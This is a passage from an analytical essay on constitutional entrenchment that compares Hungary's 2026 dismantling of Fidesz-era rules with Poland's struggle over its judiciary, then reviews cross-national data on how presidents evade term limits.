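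Long terms protected officials in the same way. Constitutional Court judges served 12-year terms, while the president of the Supreme Court and the head of the office that runs the courts served nine-year terms. Long terms are a common way to make officials independent of politicians, since a judge who does not need reappointment is freer to rule against the government. But they also preserve the influence of whoever makes the first appointments. Gizińska describes them as one of the pillars of Orbán's system.

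An opposition party that won 110 of the 199 seats could have formed a government and passed ordinary laws, but it could not have rewritten the tax rules that Fidesz had placed in cardinal laws. The president, whom Fidesz had chosen, could lawfully have sent the party's ordinary laws to a Constitutional Court full of Fidesz appointees. The Budget Council, a small body, could lawfully have vetoed the state budget, and if parliament had not adopted a budget by the end of March, the president would have had the legal power to dissolve it.

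### The 2026 reversal

Tisza, a centre-right party led by Péter Magyar, won the election of 12 April 2026 with a record turnout of about 79 percent. It won 141 seats, eight more than it needed to amend the constitution. Fidesz and its ally won 52, and the far-right party Our Homeland won six. *Elections in Hungary*, published by the Polish research institute OSW, gives Tisza 138 seats, based on the preliminary count.

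Fidesz's own electoral law, which favours whichever party comes first, helped to produce this majority. Sadurski (2026), in *Magyar’s Constitutional Moment*, notes that the result was almost the reverse of 2022, when Fidesz had also turned 54 percent of the vote into more than two-thirds of the seats.

Magyar's government took office on 12 May (Uitz 2026, *Out of Illiberal Christian Democracy*). In June parliament passed the 16th Amendment, which limits a prime minister to eight years in office. The limit includes years already served, so Orbán cannot return to the post.

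The next target was the president, Tamás Sulyok, whom the Fidesz majority had elected in 2024. Hungary's president is largely ceremonial but signs laws and can refer them to the Constitutional Court. Magyar accused Sulyok of failing to defend the constitution under Orbán and repeatedly called on him to resign, but Sulyok refused. In June he asked the Constitutional Court whether parliament could use a constitutional amendment to end an official's term. Seven judges asked to withdraw because of conflicts of interest, and the Court's president took the case off the agenda. The Court would have struggled to help him anyway, because Fidesz had barred it in 2013 from reviewing the content of amendments.

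Parliament passed the 17th Amendment on 13 July by 139 votes to six, while Fidesz boycotted the session, according to KIRO 7's *Hungary passes constitutional amendment to remove Orbán-era president* (2026). Sulyok then signed the amendment, which ended his own term, as bne IntelliNews' *Hungary's president signs constitutional amendment ending his own mandate* reported. It took effect on 19 July, and he left office the next day. On 11 August parliament elected Baka, the chief justice whom Fidesz had removed, to succeed him. Baka received 140 votes, according to Kyiv Independent's *Hungarian parliament elects new president after ousting Orban ally* (2026).

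The 17th Amendment also changed the Constitutional Court. It brought back an age limit of 70, which ended the terms of four of the 15 judges, including the Court's president, on 1 September. New judges will serve nine years instead of 12. The judges regained the right to elect their own president, and the Court regained full power to review tax and budget laws.

Parliament removed tax policy, public finances, state assets and sales of farmland from the areas that require cardinal laws. It also abolished the Budget Council's veto. Tisza did not need these changes to govern, since it already had two-thirds of the seats. The changes will mainly benefit later governments with smaller majorities, which could include one led by Fidesz.

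Work on replacing the Fundamental Law had barely begun by December. On 4 December the government published a draft law on how to prepare a new constitution, and the public can comment on it until 15 January (Molnár 2026, *Már lehet véleményezni az alkotmányozási folyamatról szóló jogszabályt*). Under the plan described in Portfolio's *Nyilvános az alkotmányozási folyamatról szóló társadalmi egyeztetés* (2026), the government would write the text and a 40-member body would review it. The governing party would nominate ten members, the parliamentary opposition six, and parties without a parliamentary group four. Civil society groups, legal bodies and academic institutions would nominate the other 20. The government could reject the body's advice but would have to explain why in detail. The plan sets no deadline, and voters would decide on the final text in a referendum.

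This is more inclusive than the process in 2011, but much of the restraint is voluntary. Fazekas, Kádár and Novoszádek point out in *Temporary fixes and long-term commitments* (2026) that Tisza could legally adopt a constitution with its own votes. The referendum could be the strongest check. Under the current rules, it is valid only if at least half of the 8.1 million eligible voters cast valid votes, and Tisza received only 3.3 million votes in April. An article in Magyar Nemzet, a daily that supports Fidesz, suggests that an opposition boycott could therefore block the new constitution (*Ráéghet az alkotmányozás ígérete Magyar Péterékre*, 2026). But the turnout requirement is part of the Fundamental Law, so Tisza could lower it by a two-thirds vote, just as Fidesz removed the four-fifths rule.

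Changing the electoral system might do more than any new amendment rule. HNonline's *Maďarsku hrozí ústavný chaos. Tisza už chystá reformu, ktorá zmení politické pravidlá* (2026) reports that in July a deputy leader of Tisza's parliamentary group said the party wanted more proportional elections, so that no single party could win a constitutional majority. If seats had matched votes in 2026, Tisza's 54 percent would have given it about 107 seats. That is 26 short of the two-thirds already required to amend the constitution, so Tisza would have had to bargain with other parties.

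### Whether the restoration repeats the method

Many critics of Orbán objected to the 17th Amendment. Human Rights Watch's *Hungary* (2026) warned in June that the plan was rushed, lacked due process and recalled the Fidesz era. The government gave the public five days to comment. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee, a human rights organisation, asked for more time in its *Draft 17th Amendment to the Fundamental Law* (2026), arguing that following the correct procedure would deprive the outgoing officials of an easy objection.

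Sulyok put his case to the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law. In Sándor Palace's *Questions adressed to the Venice Commission* (2026), published by the president's office, he complained that the government relied on its mandate and his unpopularity instead of showing that he met the grounds for removal in the Fundamental Law. Gizińska worries more broadly that any later government with two-thirds of the seats could use the precedent to remove officials it dislikes.

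The constitutional lawyer Nóra Chronowski defends the removal of President Sulyok in Verfassungsblog's *The New Constitutional Amendment and the Removal of the President* (2026). She accepts it as an exceptional, temporary step towards a new constitutional order, and she thinks the ordinary impeachment procedure would not have worked. The office keeps its powers, and the amendment does not bar Sulyok from standing again. She also notes that he signed a 2025 amendment allowing the government to suspend some people's citizenship, and that he objected to constitutional change only when his own job was at risk.

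Sulyok's right to stand again meant little, since the majority that removed him would choose the winner. His silence in 2025 is a reason to doubt his motives, but his legal argument could still be right. The point about impeachment is the most persuasive. If a party fills the bodies that decide on removals with its own appointees, a successor that uses only the ordinary procedure may be unable to remove any of them.

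Fazekas and colleagues, who work for the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, take a position between the two. They think Sulyok's failures could justify removing him, but they fault the government for doing it in one sentence of the amendment, with almost no explanation of why it chose this method over others. They would have gone further on the Constitutional Court, ending the terms of all judges whom Fidesz elected without meaningful opposition involvement and giving today's opposition a role in choosing their successors. This test would have addressed what was wrong with the appointments. The age limit removed four judges for being over 70, which is uncomfortably close to Fidesz's use of a retirement age in 2012, even though the limit of 70 had existed before.

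The hardest part to defend is a new 12-year limit on serving in parliament. It counts past service, so it will bar 22 of Fidesz's 52 members from standing at the next election. It will affect few Tisza members for now because the party is new. Fazekas and colleagues call it the most problematic provision in the amendment. Fidesz politician Balázs Hidvéghi calls the retroactive limit unacceptable (Infostart, *Hidvéghi Balázs*, 2026), and independent critics largely agree with his party on this point. Although removing Orbán's appointees may be necessary to restore fair competition, the limit makes competition less fair by keeping two-fifths of the main opposition's members off the next ballot.

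Hartwich (2026), in *Using Orbán tactics to purge opponents is wrong way to clean up Hungary*, thinks Magyar should at least have waited for the Venice Commission's opinion, which he expected within another six weeks. That estimate was optimistic, because by late November the commission was still only planning to discuss the matter, together with questions from the government, on 11 and 12 December, according to Sereg (2026), in *Egyre több a kérdőjel Sulyok Tamás ügyében, a kormány lépése is bekavart*. A short wait might not have produced an opinion, but a government with a four-year term could have held a consultation of several weeks with very little loss.

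The restoration therefore repeats Fidesz's method, in that one party used its two-thirds majority to change the constitution quickly and remove its opponents' appointees, but its direction is partly different. Tisza gave the Constitutional Court more power over the government's budgets, limited its own prime minister's time in office and made it easier for a later government to change policy. Fidesz mostly did the opposite after 2010. The test of direction from the theory of legal backsliding favours Tisza on these points and counts against it on the 12-year limit. The new constitution will be better evidence, because the government will no longer be able to defend its choices as temporary.

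### How strong a test Hungary was

On the most pessimistic reading, entrenchment failed. Hungary had a powerful constitutional court, a supermajority requirement for amending the constitution, and an extra rule against replacing it one-sidedly. Fidesz got past all three within three years, mainly through lawful changes.

Defenders of entrenchment can reply that Hungary's two-thirds threshold was hardly a test of entrenchment, because the winner of an ordinary election could meet it alone. This reply could become an excuse, since one can call any rule too weak after it fails. But the weakness in Hungary was visible beforehand. A coalition had already won more than two-thirds of the seats in 1994, which is why parliament adopted the four-fifths rule.

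Some evidence suggests that the two-thirds rule also worked when Fidesz could not meet it alone. Fidesz lost its supermajority in a by-election in February 2015. In 2016 it needed Jobbik's support to pass an amendment on terrorist emergencies. In November that year, its amendment against resettling migrants in Hungary received 131 votes, two short of the requirement. Parliament adopted a version of that amendment in June 2018, after Fidesz had regained its two-thirds majority. The rule had not stopped Fidesz in 2010, but it later forced the party to bargain over one amendment and delayed another by 19 months. These are only two amendments, and Fidesz had already secured the changes it needed most.

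Hungary therefore proves only that a government can lawfully dismantle an entrenched constitution when one party can meet the amendment rule alone. It does not show how often this happens or whether a stronger rule would have prevented it. Fidesz was unusually disciplined and faced a divided opposition, and a determined government might have found a way around a better rule, as Poland's government did even though it lacked the votes to amend the constitution. The events of 2026 are not an independent second test, because Tisza used the same two-thirds rule and benefited from a similar electoral bonus.

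The third reading is that entrenchment served the people who had eroded the system. Fidesz met the two-thirds requirement when it wanted to change the rules, then relied on it to stop others from changing them back. An entrenching rule protects whatever is in the text, whether that is an independent court or a governing party's tax policy. The cardinal laws and long terms would have constrained almost any successor, but not one with two-thirds of the seats. With nine fewer seats, Tisza would still have won the election but would have needed opposition votes to remove any of these constraints.

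## Case study: Poland since 2015

Unlike Fidesz, which had the votes to rewrite Hungary's constitution, Poland's Law and Justice party (PiS) never had enough votes to amend Poland's while it governed from 2015 to 2023. It still took control of much of the judiciary by passing ordinary statutes and refusing to perform duties that the constitution imposes.

### An amendment rule that PiS could not meet

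Poland adopted its constitution in 1997. According to SIGMA, a public administration programme run by the OECD and the EU, an amendment needs two-thirds of the votes in the Sejm, the lower house of parliament, with at least half the members present. It then needs an absolute majority in the Senate. Changes to the chapters on basic principles, individual rights and the amendment rule itself can also go to a referendum.

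PiS and its allies won 235 of the Sejm's 460 seats in 2015 and the same number in 2019. With every member voting, they needed 307 votes to amend the constitution, so they were 72 short. The threshold was a share of the votes cast, so the opposition had to turn up to block an amendment. If all 235 voted for one, at least 118 of the other 225 members had to vote against it. PiS lost its Senate majority in 2019. Parliament last amended the constitution in 2009, so the text stayed the same throughout PiS's eight years in power.

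### What PiS did by statute and refusal

PiS began with the Constitutional Tribunal, which can strike down statutes. Under Article 194 of the constitution, the Sejm elects the Tribunal's 15 judges individually for nine-year terms. In October 2015, shortly before the election, the outgoing Sejm elected five judges. Three of the seats fell vacant in November, before the new Sejm met. The other two fell vacant in December, so the outgoing coalition had claimed two appointments that belonged to the new Sejm.

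President Andrzej Duda, a PiS ally, refused to swear in any of the five judges the old Sejm had elected. The new Sejm elected five of its own, and Duda swore them in. A day later the Tribunal ruled that the old Sejm had validly filled the three November seats but not the two December ones, according to Infor.pl's *Sędziowie, dublerzy i wakaty. Kto jest kim w Trybunale Konstytucyjnym?* PiS had therefore used a fair complaint about two seats to fill all five, and three of its judges had taken seats that already had lawful occupants. Poles call these three *dublerzy*, or doubles.

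The next provision to fail was Article 190, which makes the Tribunal's rulings final and requires their immediate publication. A ruling takes effect only once the government publishes it in the official journal. In December 2015 PiS passed a statute requiring at least 13 judges to sit in the most important cases. Only 12 judges had undisputed seats, so the Tribunal could not obey the statute without seating a judge whose appointment was disputed. In March 2016 the 12 judges applied the constitution directly and struck the statute down. The government refused to publish the ruling, arguing that the Tribunal had broken the procedural rules it was reviewing. It published the text in 2018, with a note calling the ruling unlawful.

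By then the Tribunal no longer opposed the government. Its president's term ended in December 2016, about 13 months after PiS took office, and Duda replaced him with Julia Przyłębska, a PiS nominee. She let the doubles hear cases. PiS nominees became a majority in 2017.

A 2017 statute gave the justice minister six months to dismiss the presidents of ordinary courts without stating reasons, and he removed about 150 presidents and vice-presidents. Article 173 of the constitution makes the courts independent of the other branches, but no article protects the term of a local court's president.

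The constitution was more specific about the Supreme Court. Article 183 gives its First President a six-year term. In 2018 PiS lowered the judges' retirement age from 70 to 65, which would have removed First President Małgorzata Gersdorf almost two years early. She cited Article 183 and kept coming to work. That October the EU's Court of Justice ordered Poland to suspend the change, and parliament soon reversed it. Gersdorf served out her term, but Duda then replaced her with a judge whom PiS's new judicial council had nominated to the Supreme Court.

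That council, the National Council of the Judiciary, nominates judges for every court except the Tribunal. Article 187 reserves 15 of its 25 seats for judges and sets a four-year term, but it doesn't expressly specify who elects the 15. Other judges had always elected them. In 2017 PiS gave that power to the Sejm. Because of this change, the European network of judicial councils suspended the Polish council in 2018 and expelled it in 2021, according to Wprost's *Przełomowa zapowiedź nowego szefa KRS. W tle decyzja z czasów PiS*. PiS also ended the sitting members' terms early, which is much harder to reconcile with Article 187 than the change in who elects them.

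PiS then created a Disciplinary Chamber within the Supreme Court and filled it with the new council's nominees. The chamber could suspend judges and lift their immunity from prosecution. Critics, including some Supreme Court judges, considered it an extraordinary court, which Article 175 of the constitution permits only in wartime.

PiS could defend its actions more plausibly where the legal text was less precise. PiS could describe the Sejm's election of the council as one reading of an unclear article, and the dismissal of court presidents as ordinary court administration. It had no comparable defence for electing judges to occupied seats or withholding a ruling from publication. Precise text did not prevent either of those steps, but it made them easier to identify as breaches, which matters only if someone can act on that.

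### What the surviving text still did

Some Polish judges did act on the surviving text. In November 2019 Paweł Juszczyszyn, a judge in Olsztyn, asked to see who had endorsed the candidates for the new council, to determine whether a judge it had nominated held office lawfully. The Disciplinary Chamber suspended him a few months later, and he did not return to work until 2022. In January 2020 three chambers of the Supreme Court declared that judges nominated by the new council should not hear cases. The Tribunal, by then controlled by PiS, ruled three months later that this resolution was unconstitutional. Judges could use the text to explain what was wrong, but it did not protect them or determine whose interpretation would prevail.

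The European courts were harder for PiS to control. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that a Tribunal panel including one of the doubles was not a "tribunal established by law". It based this largely on Polish law, including Article 194 and the Tribunal's own ruling from December 2015. If PiS had been able to amend Article 194 to validate its appointments, the applicant would have had a weaker case.

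The EU's Court of Justice relied mostly on EU law on judicial independence, which would have bound Poland even if it had amended its constitution. In July 2021 the court ruled against Poland's disciplinary system for judges. When Poland did not comply with an order to suspend the Disciplinary Chamber, the court fined it €1 million a day, later halved, for a total of more than €500 million. The EU also withheld much larger sums in recovery funds. Poland replaced the chamber in 2022, but many judges in the new body also got their posts through the disputed council (Harper 2026, *Polish president makes key Supreme Court appointment as judicial dispute persists*).

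In two decisions in 2021, the Tribunal refused to accept that rulings by the European courts bound Poland. According to ČT24's *Polská ústavní krize. Jak reagovaly evropské instituce?*, the Court of Justice found in December 2025 that the Tribunal had broken EU law, and that it was not an independent and impartial court because of irregularities in the 2015 appointments and in Przyłębska's selection. The ruling came ten years after the disputed appointments and two years after PiS had left government.

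### Repair after the 2023 election

PiS came first in the October 2023 election but won only 194 seats. A coalition led by Donald Tusk won 248 and took office in December.

The new government could not meet the amendment rule either. It drafted an amendment to replace every judge on the Tribunal, and the Venice Commission reviewed the draft in December 2024. Radio Zachód's *Zakończenie kadencji sędziów Trybunału Konstytucyjnego. Komisja Wenecka zabrała głos* reports that the commission noted the draft had no chance of passing. The commission also objected to the substance, warning that any later majority large enough to amend the constitution could use the precedent to replace the judges again.

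Ordinary statutes were nearly as difficult to enact. Overriding a presidential veto takes three-fifths of the votes in the Sejm, or 276 if everyone votes, and the coalition was 28 short. In December 2023 Duda vetoed a spending bill that included money for the public broadcasters, which the government had just taken over. In 2024, instead of signing bills on the judicial council and the Tribunal, he sent them to the Tribunal itself, where judges whose own status was in dispute could rule on the proposed remedy. Karol Nawrocki, another PiS ally, succeeded Duda in August 2025 and has also obstructed the government's court reforms.

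The government turned to steps that didn't need the president's signature. It stopped publishing the Tribunal's rulings, according to Hindustan Times' *Poland’s president won’t swear in judges and its government won’t publish rulings*. It had a better reason than PiS did in 2016, since a European court had already found a Tribunal panel unlawful because it included one of the doubles. But withholding every ruling disregarded the same Article 190. The Venice Commission suggested the milder option of publishing rulings by improperly composed panels with notes on their legal status.

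The judicial council was easier to repair, because its judicial members' four-year terms ended in May 2026. The Sejm elected 15 new members under the statute that PiS had passed. Judges' assemblies had already endorsed the 13 candidates whom the coalition supported, according to Dziennik.pl's *Sejm wybrał nowych członków KRS. PiS zbojkotowało głosowanie*. The other two came from PiS and the far-right Confederation, because the statute guarantees each parliamentary group a candidate. The new council chose as its chair Dariusz Zawistowski, who had chaired the council when PiS dissolved it in 2018, according to OKO.press's *Ofensywa praworządnościowa. Sędzia SN Zawistowski nowym szefem KRS* (2026). Judges regained a say in who sits on the council, but the next Sejm can disregard their endorsements without changing the law.

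A new council does not settle the status of judges whom the old one nominated. IPS Journal's *Who gets to judge?* counts more than 2,000 people who had been appointed or promoted as judges through the disputed procedure by 2023. Under Article 179, the president appoints judges on the council's nomination. Defenders of the disputed judges can point out that the president did appoint them, while critics reply that an unlawfully composed council could not make a valid nomination. Removing all of these judges could bring the courts to a standstill, but leaving them in place rewards the breach. They may also hear cases about each other, or about the politicians who changed the system.

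### The struggle over the Tribunal in 2026

Three seats on the Tribunal became vacant in December 2024, and the coalition left them unfilled for about 15 months. In March 2026 the Sejm elected six judges, but Nawrocki accepted the oaths of only two. His office said it had serious doubts about the Sejm's procedure. The government replied that his role was ceremonial and that he was trying to veto judges parliament had chosen, according to Anews' *Poland heads for constitutional crisis as gov’t bypasses president on judge swearing-in* (2026). The other four took their oaths in parliament, but Bogdan Święczkowski, the Tribunal's president and a former PiS deputy justice minister, refused to let them hear cases.

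In October the Venice Commission largely agreed with the government. It advised that if the president refuses an oath, the judge should be able to complete it without him, as long as the essential formalities remain. Rzeczpospolita's *Komisja Wenecka uderza w Nawrockiego. Jednoznaczne stanowisko ws. sędziów TK* notes that the duty to take the oath before the president comes from an ordinary statute, not the constitution. The coalition could normally repeal such a statute by simple majority, but Nawrocki could veto the repeal and keep his leverage. His spokesman dismissed the opinion as advisory.

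On 30 October Anna Korwin-Piotrowska, one of the judges whose oath Nawrocki had refused, suspended Święczkowski and his deputy for a month and took charge of the Tribunal. Rzeczpospolita's *Rok 2026 bez wyroków TK ze skarg konstytucyjnych* (2026) reports that she accused Święczkowski of deciding no citizens' constitutional complaints in 2026. Riot police held back protesters, and Nawrocki turned back from a trip to Africa and entered the Tribunal's building. Four days later eight judges, all elected by the current Sejm, held a general assembly. The assembly normally needs ten of the 15 judges, according to Notes From Poland's *Disputed Polish constitutional court holds first meeting after takeover by government-backed judges* (2026), but those present decided that eight were enough. Eight is two-thirds of the 12 judges who remain if one leaves out the two suspended judges and the last remaining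 double, just as ten is two-thirds of 15.

The suspension divided lawyers who agree that PiS captured the Tribunal. Scheppele, Pech and Kisilowski (2026), in *Whose Coup?*, defended it as a lawful and necessary step towards restoring the rule of law. Szwed (2026), in *MMA Fighters Will Not Restore the Rule of Law*, doubted its legality and thought the Tribunal needed to regain its credibility and authority. Thunder, in *You Cannot Restore the Rule of Law by Breaking It*, objected more specifically that Korwin-Piotrowska relied on a suspension power borrowed from the law on ordinary courts, and that even that law lets only the justice minister suspend a court's president.

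The IPS Journal article partly answers this by arguing that Święczkowski never lawfully became president, because people who were not judges took part in nominating him. If so, a rule protecting court presidents would not cover him, but it would still be unclear whether one judge could borrow the power at all. Koncewicz (2026), in *On the Tragic Constitutional Price of Doing Nothing*, argues that asking only whether the step was legally correct suits normal times but is inadequate now. He may be right about Poland, but PiS also believed it was rescuing the state in 2015, and anyone who thinks the times are extraordinary can claim the same exception.

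On 26 November a disciplinary court of three Tribunal judges suspended Święczkowski for 12 months and found the original suspension lawful (OKO.press, *TK zawiesił prezesa Święczkowskiego na 12 miesięcy*, 2026). The ruling is unlikely to persuade his supporters. The current Sejm had elected all three judges, and only one had taken her oath before the president, according to naTemat's *Święczkowskiego czeka dyscyplinarka. Skład wylosowany, ważna rola... Piotrowicza*. For the longer term, ECFR's *Crisis in Poland* proposes that both political camps agree on a new Tribunal under new rules, and suggests this might become possible after the 2027 election.

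### Whether the unamended text helped repair

The constitution's text helped the coalition in two ways. PiS could not legalise its breaches, so the coalition did not need an amendment to argue that the doubles had never been judges. The constitution also limits council members to four-year terms, so the coalition could replace them by waiting for their terms to end. PiS had cut such terms short in 2018, but it could not give its own nominees longer ones in the constitution.

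The president's veto obstructed the coalition's repairs more than the amendment rule did. The amendment rule blocked one proposal, to replace the whole Tribunal, which the Venice Commission had good reasons to dislike anyway. The veto protected statutes that PiS had passed by simple majority while it had a friendly president. With 276 seats, enough to override a veto, or with a cooperative president, the coalition could have changed how the Sejm elects the council and how Tribunal judges take their oaths without amending the constitution. Because the constitution had not been amended, it was easier to say what lawful repair would look like, but the government still lacked the power to carry it out.

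### Poland and Hungary compared

| | Hungary under Fidesz | Poland under PiS |
|---|---|---|
| Vote share at the first victory | 53% (2010) | 38% (2015) |
| Share of seats in the only or lower chamber | 68% | 51% |
| Constitutional text | Replaced, then amended | Unchanged |
| Time until control of the constitutional court | About three years | Under two years |
| Time in power | 16 years | 8 years |
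| Successor's share of seats | 71% | 54% |

Hungary and Poland both require a two-thirds vote to amend the constitution. Poland adds a Senate vote and a possible referendum, but the main difference is that Fidesz had enough seats to reach two-thirds and PiS did not. The comparison therefore shows what can happen when a government meets a two-thirds rule and when it falls short. It is weaker evidence about the effect of writing a harder rule.

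Hungary's Fidesz won two-thirds of the seats in 2014 with 45 percent of the vote, while PiS won 51 percent of the seats in 2019 with 44 percent. Electoral systems explain much of this gap. Article 96 of Poland's constitution requires proportional elections to the Sejm, and PiS could not change it without a two-thirds majority, which proportional elections made hard to win. This entrenched clause seems to have worked without anyone having to enforce it in court. Its protection was incomplete, since PiS won its first majority with 38 percent of the vote, partly because about a sixth of the votes went to parties that won no seats.

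PiS lacked the two-thirds majority needed to amend the constitution, but this did not slow its takeover of the Constitutional Tribunal. It captured the Tribunal faster than Fidesz captured Hungary's Constitutional Court, because it ignored rulings that Fidesz overrode by amendment. The amendment rule made more difference to the top judges' terms. Fidesz removed Chief Justice Baka early and he was not reinstated, while in Poland Gersdorf kept her post until her term ended. Much of the credit for that goes to the EU court, which acted within months.

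The rule's effect on the 2023 election is harder to judge. PiS faced a large, experienced opposition, while Fidesz faced a fragmented one for most of its time in power. Fidesz's allies came to own most of Hungary's news media. In Poland the private broadcaster TVN remained independent, partly because Duda vetoed a 2021 bill that would have forced its American owner to sell. Because of these differences, Poland might have changed governments sooner than Hungary even if the two countries had had the same amendment rules.

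Time in power cannot simply be factored out of the comparison, because the rule may have affected it. Fidesz used its two-thirds majority to rewrite the electoral law, which helped it win again and gave it longer to place loyalists. Poland's rule probably kept proportional elections in place and prevented PiS from requiring a two-thirds vote to reverse its policies. The rule did not protect the Tribunal, and two countries are too few to say how much it contributed to PiS's defeat.

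Poland compares less well with Hungary on repairing the damage. Hungary's new government removed the president and several Constitutional Court judges within four months of taking office, because it could meet the same rule that Fidesz had met. By November 2026, Poland's government had been in office for almost three years and was still arguing over who ran the Tribunal.

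## Counts across countries: how presidents get past term limits

Researchers study Hungary and Poland because governments there dismantled constitutional limits, so those cases alone can't show how often entrenched rules fail. That requires counting the rules that held as well. *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (Versteeg, Horley and colleagues, 2020) counts both for presidential term limits in 106 countries since 2000.

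### Why term limits are a good test

A term limit caps how long one person can serve as president. The most common limit is two consecutive terms. Some countries let a former president return after sitting out a term, and others, mostly in Latin America, allow only one term. The limit is usually in the constitution and therefore entrenched.

The rule is also unusually clear, since counting a president's terms takes less judgment than deciding whether a government respects free speech. A term limit binds one identifiable person on a date known years ahead, so researchers can list the presidents who were approaching their limit and check what each of them did.

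How clear a rule is also affects how governments get around it. China's government routinely violates the constitution's free speech clause without amending it, as Versteeg and colleagues point out. But to let Xi Jinping stay president beyond ten years, the Communist Party first removed the term limit from the constitution in 2018.

Term limits are easier to defend than vaguer rules because opponents can point to an obvious breach. But the person they bind is usually the country's most powerful politician and may have a lot to lose by leaving office.

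### Who tried to stay and who left

Versteeg and colleagues counted 234 occasions on which a president's last permitted term ran out. A president can appear more than once, as Colombia's Álvaro Uribe does for 2006 and 2010. The count leaves out presidents whose terms had not expired by August 2018, such as China's Xi Jinping.

Someone tried to evade the limit on 60 of these occasions. A formal step, such as introducing an amendment or bringing a court case, always counted as an attempt. For informal proposals, the researchers considered whether the president had taken concrete steps and whether the proposal had caused unrest or intimidation. Zambia's Frederick Chiluba counts as having tried and failed, because his side bullied opponents and drafted a bill before he gave up. Argentina's Cristina Fernández de Kirchner does not count as having tried, because she never acted on her supporters'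 suggestion of a third term.

Leaders who first came to power through democratic elections made 46 of the 60 attempts. The paper reports that about one-third of presidents tried, although 60 out of 234 is 26 percent. Outside the world's strongest democracies, the share was about half.

Forty of the 60 attempts succeeded. Looking only at successful attempts like these, as much of the literature on legal backsliding does, including Landau's 2013 article, would suggest that term limits always fail. The limits failed in 67 percent of all attempts, and in 17 percent of cases when the 174 occasions on which nobody tried are included. *On the Evasion of Executive Term Limits*, an earlier global survey by Ginsburg, Melton and Elkins, found that presidents who stayed on had mostly amended the constitution and had sometimes replaced it, but it did not cover failed attempts.

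The 17 percent figure doesn't show that term limits made the other presidents leave, since some wanted to retire or followed a norm of leaving. Most US presidents respected a two-term custom long before the constitution required it. The figure also averages over very different countries. Outside the strongest democracies, if half of presidents try to stay and two-thirds of those succeed, about a third get past the limit.

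A count of occasions also doesn't show how long some evasions last. Uganda abolished its term limit in 2005, so President Yoweri Museveni, who took power in 1986, never faced another one. In 2017, parliament removed the constitution's maximum age of 75, which would have kept him from running again.

### Five strategies

Versteeg and colleagues sorted the attempts by their main strategy.

| Main strategy | Attempts | Successes | Success rate in the paper |
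|---|---|---|---|
| Amend the constitution | 40 | 25 | 60% |
| Get a court to reinterpret or remove the limit | 6 | 5 | 83% |
| Install a successor the president can control | 6 | 2 | 33% |
| Adopt a new constitution and restart the count of terms | 5 | 5 | 100% |
| Delay the election | 3 | 3 | 100% |

The exact rate for amendment is 62.5 percent. Nine attempts combined strategies, and all nine succeeded.

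Controlling a successor is difficult. Vladimir Putin managed it in Russia between 2008 and 2012, when he served as prime minister under Dmitry Medvedev. But in Kenya, Daniel arap Moi chose the inexperienced Uhuru Kenyatta as his party's candidate in 2002. Senior colleagues whom Moi had passed over joined the opposition, and Kenyatta lost. Presidents can also stay in office by delaying an election, but they need a plausible excuse. In Angola, President José Eduardo dos Santos could point to the aftermath of the civil war, which ended in 2002. He kept giving reasons to wait, and the next presidential vote took place in 2012.

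None of the 60 attempts ignored the constitution outright. Versteeg and colleagues list nine earlier cases, between 1870 and 1993, in which leaders did. But some of the recent leaders barely complied. Niger's president, Mamadou Tandja, wanted a referendum in 2009 to give himself three more years, although the constitution made its two-term limit unamendable. When the Constitutional Court ruled against him, he replaced the judges and took emergency powers without the parliamentary approval the constitution required. He held and won the referendum, but the army overthrew him in February 2010.

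The paper counts legal victories as successes, even when the president did not stay in office. Senegal's Abdoulaye Wade persuaded a court that his first term did not count under a new constitution, then lost the 2012 election, partly because voters resented the manoeuvre. Bolivia's Evo Morales won a court ruling in 2017, but resigned in November 2019 after protests over a disputed election, before his extra term could begin. If success meant starting another term, the rate would fall to four out of five for new constitutions and four out of six for courts. Courts would then be only slightly more successful than amendments, although a proper recount would also have to check the 25 successful amendments.

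The pessimistic reading is that presidents who challenge an entrenched limit usually win. A more hopeful reading is that 15 of the 20 failures were attempts at amendment, the route that entrenchment directly obstructs. But presidents who used a court or a new constitution nearly always got the legal result they wanted. This fits the idea that a strict amendment rule blocks one route and leaves others open, but there are too few cases of the other routes to prove it.

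### Why amendments failed

In 12 of the 15 failed amendments, presidents met resistance they had not expected. Versteeg and colleagues suggest that autocratic leaders misjudge their popularity because people hide their views under social pressure. Amendments are also visible, which helps opponents who agree on little else unite against them.

In some cases, resistance and the amendment rule together stopped the president. In 2002, Malawi's president, Bakili Muluzi, tried to abolish the term limit. His party lacked the required two-thirds majority, so he used bribery and intimidation to win over other legislators. Churches, students and civil society groups campaigned against the bill, some members of his own party rebelled, and it fell three votes short. It would have passed easily if it had needed only a simple majority. A later proposal to allow just one extra term never left committee.

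In Burkina Faso, the threshold alone would probably not have saved the term limit. President Blaise Compaoré seemed to have the votes to amend the constitution in 2014, after 27 years in power. Tens of thousands of people protested, some of them burned the parliament building, and the army forced him to resign.

Paraguay's constitution allows a president only one term. In 2017 the party of President Horacio Cartes allied with supporters of two former presidents who also wanted to run again. The Senate approved an amendment, but the lower house still had to vote on it, which left time for opposition to grow. Rioters set fire to the Congress building, and a protester died in the unrest. The Catholic Church opposed the plan, and Cartes announced in a letter to the archbishop of Asunción that he would not run. The lower house then rejected the amendment.

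Two constitutions can both require a two-thirds vote to pass an amendment and still give the opposition very different chances of blocking it, depending on whether the two chambers vote jointly or separately. Suppose a president has 150 supporters in a 200-member lower house and 20 in a 50-member senate. If the chambers vote jointly, the president needs 167 votes and has 170. If they vote separately, the amendment passes the lower house but falls 14 votes short in the senate. *Legalistic autocrats* (2025) studies how joint and separate voting affect compliance with term limits, using a new dataset of amendment rules in third-wave democratisers, countries that moved towards democracy from the 1970s onwards.

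The finding about popular resistance could exaggerate the share of failures that protest explains, because the researchers relied partly on unrest to decide whether an informal proposal counted as an attempt. A proposal that a president quietly dropped was therefore less likely to enter the data. This would not affect the formal attempts, and the researchers say that few cases were doubtful.

### The court that stopped a president

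Only one court, Colombia's Constitutional Court, successfully blocked an attempt. It had allowed the amendment that gave Uribe a second term, reasoning that other institutions could still check him. Congress later approved a referendum on a third term, but the court struck it down in February 2010. It found procedural defects by seven votes to two, and held by five to four that the change was deep enough to amount to replacing the constitution, which only a constituent assembly could do. Uribe was very popular (one report put his approval rating at 90 percent), but he obeyed the ruling and left office.

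If one judge had switched sides on the second question, only the procedural objections would have remained, and Congress could perhaps have fixed those. Colombia's judges succeeded without an unamendable clause, while Niger's judges failed even though they had one to enforce. The outcome depended on whether the president would accept defeat, much more than on how the clause was worded.

Courts helped in 12 of the 40 successful evasions (30 percent). In five of the eight cases where a president used a new constitution to restart the count of terms, a court approved the argument.

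### How courts removed the limits

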